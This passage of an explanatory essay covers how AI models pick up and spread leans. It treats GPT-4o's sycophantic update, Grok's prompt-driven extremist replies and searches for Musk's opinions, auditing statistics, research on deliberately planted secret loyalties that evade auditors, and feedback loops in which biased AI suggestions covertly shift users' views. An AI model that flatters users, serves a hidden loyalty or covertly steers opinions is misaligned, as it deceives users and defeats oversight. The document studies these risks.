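Part of the cause, as with the health algorithm, was the use of a stand-in for what really mattered. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. In this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree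 with them. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

A small change in the weights can reverse what the model learns. In this invented example, each signal gives an answer up to 10 points.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 8 | 6 |
| Users' thumbs | 5 | 9 |
| Total if the main signal counts for 80% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
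| Total if the main signal counts for 60% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Users like flattery equally in both cases, but training favours the frank answer in the first case and the flattering one in the second. OpenAI only partly blames users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

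OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. None of the tests that a model had to pass covered sycophancy, and the safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of people and compared their reactions with those of other users. These people seemed to like it, but the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and stated preferences, the same sort of evidence that had helped cause the problem, so it was likely to repeat the error. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the numbers looked good, and later called that the wrong decision.

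OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI does not say how many of them talked to the new version or how many did something rash because of it. Restoring the old model protected users from further flattery but could not undo decisions they had already made.

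If a sycophantic model flattered voters on both sides of an election, the effects would mostly cancel out, like those of personalised answers. But the model also encourages everyone who is thinking of leaving a job or stopping a medicine, and those effects don't cancel out, because they all push people towards leaving or stopping.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users' ratings were good. It also planned to offer several default personalities, reasoning that no single one could suit everybody.

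### Grok's three incidents

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed publicly twice in 2025 because of its instructions. On 14 May, its account on X, Musk's social network, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok at all hours.

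In July, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X. xAI traced this to instructions, active for 16 hours, that told the bot not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. When users posted extremist remarks, it replied with extremist remarks. xAI removed the instructions and said the underlying language model had not caused the problem.

A few sentences in Grok's prompt had changed its behaviour across a social network, and deleting them changed it back. OpenAI had also changed a prompt in April to reduce flattery. Changing a prompt is much quicker than retraining a model, which is useful in an emergency but also makes it easy for one employee to do great damage.

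The third incident involved Grok 4, which came out the day after the Hitler posts. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a political question. When they asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, its searches included one for Musk's posts on the subject. xAI said it had not intended this. According to the company, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but that since xAI had made it, it should find out what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt again.

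People caught these failures because they were easy to see. Users didn't need statistics to notice that Grok had answered a question about baseball by talking about South Africa, or that it had praised Hitler. Grok also posted its replies in public, where thousands of people could compare them. Its searches for Musk's opinions were less obvious, but Grok 4 displayed them. If it had learned his opinions in training and given the same answers without searching, users would have seen nothing odd.

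GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice partly because it arrived suddenly, and regular users could compare the new version with the one they were used to. OpenAI says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. Users had come to regard any flattery in the earlier version as normal.

### How many answers an audit needs

A lean of half a point, like the one in the referendum example, would give no such warning. Suppose a model's answers vary by 20 points around their average (one standard deviation), and an auditor wants to know whether that average differs from neutral. The number of answers needed is:

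n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/b)²

Here σ is the 20-point spread and b is the lean. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a lean in a neutral model to 5%. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of finding a real lean of size b. For a lean of half a point, n is (2.8 × 40)², or about 12,500.

| Size of the lean (points) | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31 |
| 5 | 125 |
| 2 | 780 |
| 0.5 | 12,500 |
| 0.05 | 1,250,000 |

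Someone who asks one political question a day would take 34 years to collect 12,500 answers, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then. An auditor's program can collect them in hours. Together, 12,500 users with one answer each have as much evidence as the auditor, but each user sees only their own answer.

Hospitals have had the same difficulty with an algorithm that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of them used the Epic Sepsis Model, and trained professionals saw its results every day, before any outsider evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how well the system works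 across a population.

The auditor also needs many different questions. Suppose half of the variance in the answers comes from the questions, because the model leans one way on tariffs and another on gun control. If the auditor asked 100 questions 125 times each, the audit would have its 12,500 answers, but the choice of questions alone would leave an uncertainty of 1.4 points, nearly three times the half-point lean. Repeating the same questions more often would not reduce this uncertainty. To find a half-point lean across political questions in general, the auditor would need at least 6,300 different ones.

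The calculation also assumes that people agree on what a neutral answer is. If the auditor's idea of neutral is half a point off, then even with 12,500 answers the auditor may confidently find a lean that doesn't exist, or miss one that does. Obermeyer and colleagues could largely avoid this problem because they had a measure of need, the number of chronic illnesses, that did not come from the algorithm. There is no comparable independent measure of neutrality for a question about immigration policy.

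An auditor who saves the old version's answers can test whether an update shifted a model's answers without having to define neutral. Detecting a shift of half a point takes about 25,000 answers from each version. The result doesn't show which version is closer to neutral. A company could run this test before every release to catch a new lean, though it could miss one the old version already had.

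### Leans that someone put there on purpose

So far the leans have mostly been accidents, and companies were willing to remove them once they became public. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) considers models that somebody has deliberately given a lean. It defines a model as having a secret loyalty if the model advances a particular actor's interests and the people who operate, audit or use it aren't told. This actor, called the principal, could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with enough power. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions resemble such a loyalty from the outside, but they weren't one if xAI's explanation is right, because nobody put the habit there on purpose.

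Kwon and colleagues worry less about open loyalties than hidden ones, and they argue for technical research on how to detect the hidden ones. If a company announces that its model will favour its own products, customers can go elsewhere, journalists can complain and governments can regulate. None of them can react to a loyalty they don't know about. Researchers have already built small demonstration models whose loyalties auditors missed when they could only question the models.

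A secret loyalty undermines the most important part of Mullainathan's argument. The health algorithm was easy to repair because its manufacturer wanted to repair it. The people in charge of a model with a secret loyalty may have wanted the lean themselves, or may not know that an employee or a foreign government added it. One change would still reach every user, but the person best placed to make it may be working against those users.

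An auditor has one advantage, because a loyalty must favour somebody in particular, but the hard part is deciding whom to suspect. A 5-point lean that affects only one question in a hundred averages 0.05 points over all questions, and detecting it in that average would take more than a million answers. An auditor who suspects a certain company can instead ask the same questions about that company and a comparable rival. About 250 answers on each would reveal a 5-point difference. As with the fictitious job applications, the neutral answer is to treat the two alike.

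Kwon and colleagues also recommend that governments buy AI from several vendors. Rival models share many accidental errors, so variety gives only limited protection against those. It should work better against a secret loyalty, since someone who has tampered with one company's model may not have tampered with another's. The benefit depends on how the buyer uses the models. Suppose each vendor's model has an independent 5% chance of a secret loyalty. With three vendors, the chance that at least one model is disloyal rises to 14%, while the chance that all three are falls to about 1 in 8,000. If the three check each other's work before anyone acts on it, the buyer is much safer than with one. If each handles a third of the work alone, a disloyal model does less damage, but the buyer is more likely to have one.

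The same caution applies to testing tools. Kwon and colleagues want governments to obtain them independently of the models, because a company that had hidden a loyalty in its model could also supply a test that failed to find it.

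## What happens when a model's outputs return as data and decisions

A company that finds a lean in its model can remove it, but by then people will have written reviews and articles with the model's help and made choices on its advice. The company may train its next model on that text and on users' reactions to the old model, so the lean can outlast the model that introduced it. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a model's outputs change the data, opinions or decisions that shape later outputs. Experiments with thousands of people support the claim that models influence their users, but there is much less evidence that this influence reaches later models through what those users write.

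### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The writers then answered a survey about their views, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant shifted both the posts and the survey answers. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with an assistant were twice as likely as people without one to write a paragraph supporting the assistant's side.

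A model's effect on what people post may matter more to the feedback loop than its effect on their private opinions, because later models learn from what people publish, whether or not they believe it.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and five colleagues, including Jakesch, published two further experiments in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. For some of them, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Afterwards, their opinions were nearly half a point closer to the model's side on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided. The roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions also shifted. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted less,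 so new information doesn't explain the whole effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. As they wrote, GPT-4 made suggestions that leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. Their views moved towards the suggestions, while the control group's views didn't move. Most people who saw the biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and denied that the suggestions had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

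The experiments don't show why this happens. People may change their opinion to match what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or find one side's arguments easier to remember.

These assistants were deliberately one-sided, so an ordinary assistant should have a much smaller effect. Suppose the shift in opinion is proportional to the imbalance in the suggestions. An assistant that favours testing in 52% of its suggestions and opposes it in 48% has 4% of the imbalance of a completely one-sided assistant, so it would shift opinions by 0.02 points on the five-point scale. That is 0.5% of the distance between the ends of the scale, about as small as the lean in the referendum example. Neither experiment tested such a mild assistant, and both measured opinions soon after the writing.

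### How a machine can exaggerate what it learns

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a bias from people to a machine and then to other people. Its experiments involved 1,401 participants. In the main one, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" slightly more than half the time.

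The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers. A new set of people then did the same task. After each answer, they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. In a parallel chain with no AI, people saw the first group's answers before judging new faces, and other people then saw these judgments instead of the classifier's. The table gives the share of "more sad" answers at each stage.

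| | Chain with AI | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Classifier or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New people working alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| The same new people while seeing those answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The new people's bias grew with practice, and in the last 50 rounds with the classifier they chose "more sad" 61.4% of the time. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answer to the same faces, so they weren't just copying it. In the chain without AI, the last group's bias didn't grow.

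The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. People had judged only 63% of the groups correctly. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", its own tilt was 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. A classifier that can learn nothing from the faces does best by always giving the more common answer, which matches the training data 53% of the time. If it gave each answer as often as that answer appears in the data, it would match only 50.2% of the time.

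This kind of exaggeration comes from always choosing the most likely answer. A program that answered "more sad" 53% of the time would pass on the lean without enlarging it.

People also changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, but only 11% of the time when another person did. When Glickman and Sharot told people that the AI's answers came from a person, the bias still grew, but to 55.3% in the last rounds instead of 61.4%. When they presented the human answers as an AI's, the bias reached 54.6%, although the same answers had no such effect when labelled as human. The bias therefore grew both because the AI's answers were more biased and because people gave more weight to answers they thought came from an AI.

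In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a field of dots was moving to the right. They worked with several programs, one of which overstated the figure by 25 points. While they used it, their own estimates rose by about 2 points, or 8% of the program's error. In a follow-up, 50 people used only that program, for longer, and their estimates rose by about 20% of its error. An accurate program cut people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally.

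Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men, although men of any race make up 44% of financial managers in the United States. They also asked people to pick which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. People chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead did not shift towards white men.

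Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they observed only one round of the feedback loop. They did not train a second classifier on the answers of people the first had biased, or test whether the bias lasted. Their tasks also used brief glimpses of faces and dots, about which people have no firm opinions. According to *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, using generative AI can reverse stereotypes as well as amplify them.

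### What the next model learns from

Plenty of AI output is available for later models to learn from. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 15 billion AI-generated images online, and Pangram estimates that thousands of the ICLR 2026 reviews were AI-generated. How much of this material a new model learns from depends on what its developers collect and filter out.

The best-known early worry about such data concerned its quality rather than its leans. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse", in which a model performs worse because it learned from text that other models wrote. Rare things disappear first. If each model learns only from its predecessor's output, a fact that happens to be missing from one generation's documents is lost to all later generations.

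The usual remedy is to keep human-written text in the training data, which gives every generation another chance to learn the rare fact. This limits collapse. It also limits how much of a lean one model can inherit from the last, but only if the human text stays neutral. If people have moved towards the model's position, the text they write will carry the same lean, even if none of it is AI-generated.

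### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a loop can entrench false beliefs. In its mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making new measurements, which contain random errors. The AI pools everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, and each person then combines that report with their own measurements.

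The trouble is that people treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs. They count the same measurements twice, the AI pools the inflated beliefs, and the double counting starts again. Everyone becomes permanently wrong if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means discounting it by a factor of ten. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1.

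Each trip from people to the AI and back multiplies the influence of old measurements by this product. If the product is 1.1, old measurements count 117 times as much after 50 trips, and new ones, which arrive at a steady pace, cannot outweigh them. If it is 0.9, the influence of old measurements fades and new ones outweigh them. In simulations, beliefs approached the true number when the product was 0.9 and settled on a false one in all 15 runs at 1.1.

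The theorem does not establish how wrong people will be. They settle on a weighted average of mostly early measurements, and the errors in those measurements partly cancel if they are unrelated. Even if only the first measurement from each of 100 people counted, the average would typically be off by a tenth as much as one person's measurement. The error is equally likely to fall on either side. This model therefore shows how chance mistakes can become permanent, and a steady lean in the AI would be a further problem.

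The threshold is harder to reach than the formula suggests. With hundreds of millions of users, the product would exceed 1 for almost any fixed weights, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each person's view less weight as a group grows. If the AI pooled its users' beliefs but expressed only as much confidence as one average user, (N − 1)λ₁ would be 1, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than its stated confidence warranted.

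### Simulated opinions and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in words. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people began with differing opinions on subjects taken from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinion and issued a summary, and the people revised their views. On all four subjects, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

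An authority that simply averaged opinions would have left that group near 0.5, so something else pushed the group to one side. The cause may have been the model's own lean, since every participant was a copy of the same model. The copies also had instructions about how far to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence that could challenge it. The simulation shows that such a loop can produce extreme agreement, but it's a poor guide to how people behave.

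Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT's models. It covers 167,062 users over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time and fall faster after each new version of the model.

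Diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three version changes with enough data, although for one of them the result depended on the measure of diversity used. Among the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of new versions was negative on all six measures and statistically significant on two.

Three version changes are too few to rule out other causes, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. They also had to assume that WildChat's users resembled the people whose data OpenAI trained on. A more basic problem is that the measure counts which concepts people mention, not what they think of them. Two people who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate use much the same concepts, so measured diversity and people's opinions can change independently. Spiro's test of whether human forecasts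 had moved towards the models' was also inconclusive.

### How a lean accumulates

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how the steps of the loop combine. Each new model takes a share s of its lean from its predecessor and the rest from people, and its developers accidentally add a fresh lean d:

new model's lean = s × (old model's lean) + (1 − s) × (people's position) + d

Positions are measured in points from where people started, which counts as neutral. Let s, the share of a model's data that comes from the previous model, be 0.3, and let d, the lean each model adds, be 0.5 points. If people stay at neutral, the lean settles at d/(1 − s), or 0.71 points, which is somewhat larger than the 0.5 points it would be without inheritance. If s were 1, with no human data, the lean would grow without limit because each model would add another half point to the lean it inherited.

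Now suppose that people also move a fraction r of the way towards the current model in each round, with r at 0.1. The gap between the model and people settles at

d/(1 − s + r) = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 points

People move by a tenth of this gap in each round, or about 0.06 points. The model moves by the same amount because it learns from them, so the gap never closes.

| Model generation | Model's lean if people stay neutral | Model's lean if people move | People's position if they move |
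|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.17 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 1.80 | 1.17 |

An auditor who compared each model with the public opinion of its day would find a gap of about 0.6 points every time and might conclude that nothing was changing. Only a comparison with a fixed standard or with old surveys would reveal the drift.

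The drift also requires every generation's fresh lean to point the same way. If the direction varied randomly from one generation to the next, the effects would partly cancel, as the leans of separate human advisers do. After 100 generations, people would typically be about 0.6 points from where they started, instead of about 6.

The values of s and r are guesses. In the dots experiment, people took on between 8% and 20% of the program's error, but that was within a single session. In the British persuasion experiment, only two-fifths of the shift remained after a month. If the same fraction lasts until the next model, an r of 0.1 becomes 0.04 and the drift falls to less than 0.03 points a round, which is too slow for any survey to detect from one model to the next.

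### What could stop the drift

The illustration assumes that people learn about the world only from the model, but they have other sources. Suppose that what they see for themselves brings them a tenth of the way back to neutral in each round. The drift then stops with people 0.71 points from neutral and the model 1.43 points from it. If the pull back is only 2%, people end up 3.6 points away. Even weak independent evidence therefore limits the drift, though the limit may be far from neutral. Such evidence should work best for claims that events can prove wrong, such as forecasts. Nothing comparable corrects a shift in how much people value privacy or tradition, although the shift may fade as people forget what the model told them.

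Developers could also remove the fresh lean. If they did so completely after generation 20, the gap would close within a few generations, but people and models would both stay at about 1.25 points, because nothing in the loop pulls them back. Developers would also need a standard from outside the loop to find the lean. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o resulted partly from relying on ratings from the model's own users. Qiu and colleagues similarly criticize current training methods for treating human feedback as something the model can't influence.

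Resistance would reduce r. If people moved half as far towards the model, the drift would fall from 0.06 to 0.03 points a round. If they didn't move at all, the drift would stop, though the model would keep its lean of 0.71. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people resist a model they regard as partisan. In that experiment, ChatGPT had three exchanges to persuade people of the view that most economists hold. People have a reason to be on guard when a chatbot openly argues with them. Suggestions that appear inside their own sentences seem harder to resist, since the warnings in the experiment with GPT-4 failed.

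### A market that pushes back

Decisions can feed back differently from opinions, because a popular choice may become expensive or run out. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a freight market in which language models choose the carriers. Each of 50 companies has one load to send every day for 30 days. Its AI agent reads a list of up to 20 carriers, with their prices and customer ratings, and ranks three. The load goes to the first of the three with room for it. Carriers raise their prices when they turn loads away and earn ratings only from the loads they deliver.

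On the first day, when all 50 companies used GPT agents that saw every carrier, between 14 and 37 of them made the same first choice, depending on the run. Switching to another developer's model didn't help, because Claude and Gemini agents that saw the same carriers had the same favourite.

The agreement didn't last. In one run the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%, and its price reached the maximum within 13 days. On average, the three most popular carriers' share of recent first choices fell from 79% to 42%, still more than double the 18% that random choice would produce. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly, the favourite also lost its lead more slowly, but by day 30 its share was about the same. Limited capacity therefore spread the loads out, while prices determined how fast.

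This process also corrected some mistaken ratings. One carrier had a true reliability of 0.90 but a displayed rating of 0.25, based on four early reviews. Companies tried this carrier because the favourites were full or expensive, and after 81 deliveries its rating was 0.84. The recursion gives people no comparable reason to try an option that the model ranks low.

Correction was expensive, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and the companies' net benefit from shipping halved. It was also incomplete, and in some runs the top three carriers still had more than 60% of first choices at the end. Showing agents the carriers' true reliability instead of ratings made no detectable difference. Showing how much room each carrier had left worked much better, because the agents then avoided crowding from the first day. The top three carriers' final share fell to 29%, from 46% in the comparison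 runs, and the companies' net benefit doubled. Dividing the companies among GPT, Claude and Gemini reduced the share only to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The choice of model still mattered. With all 20 carriers on the list, the top three's final share was 51% when companies used Gemini and 43% when they used GPT. With Claude, it never exceeded 31% at any list length. Claude's agents had the same favourite as the others on the first day, so a test of first-day choices alone would have missed much of this difference.

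Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day agreement as a worst case, because all 50 agents had the same instructions apart from their stated priorities, such as low cost or reliability. Reliability also had no effect on whether a load arrived, so agents lost nothing by choosing an unreliable carrier. The agents saw new prices and ratings each day, but the models behind them did not learn from the market's results. A later model trained on a month of such choices might learn to prefer the carriers that had been popular.

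The correction depends on crowding, which makes a popular carrier worse for the next customer. But a political opinion doesn't become scarcer or more expensive as more people adopt it, and its popularity may even attract others.
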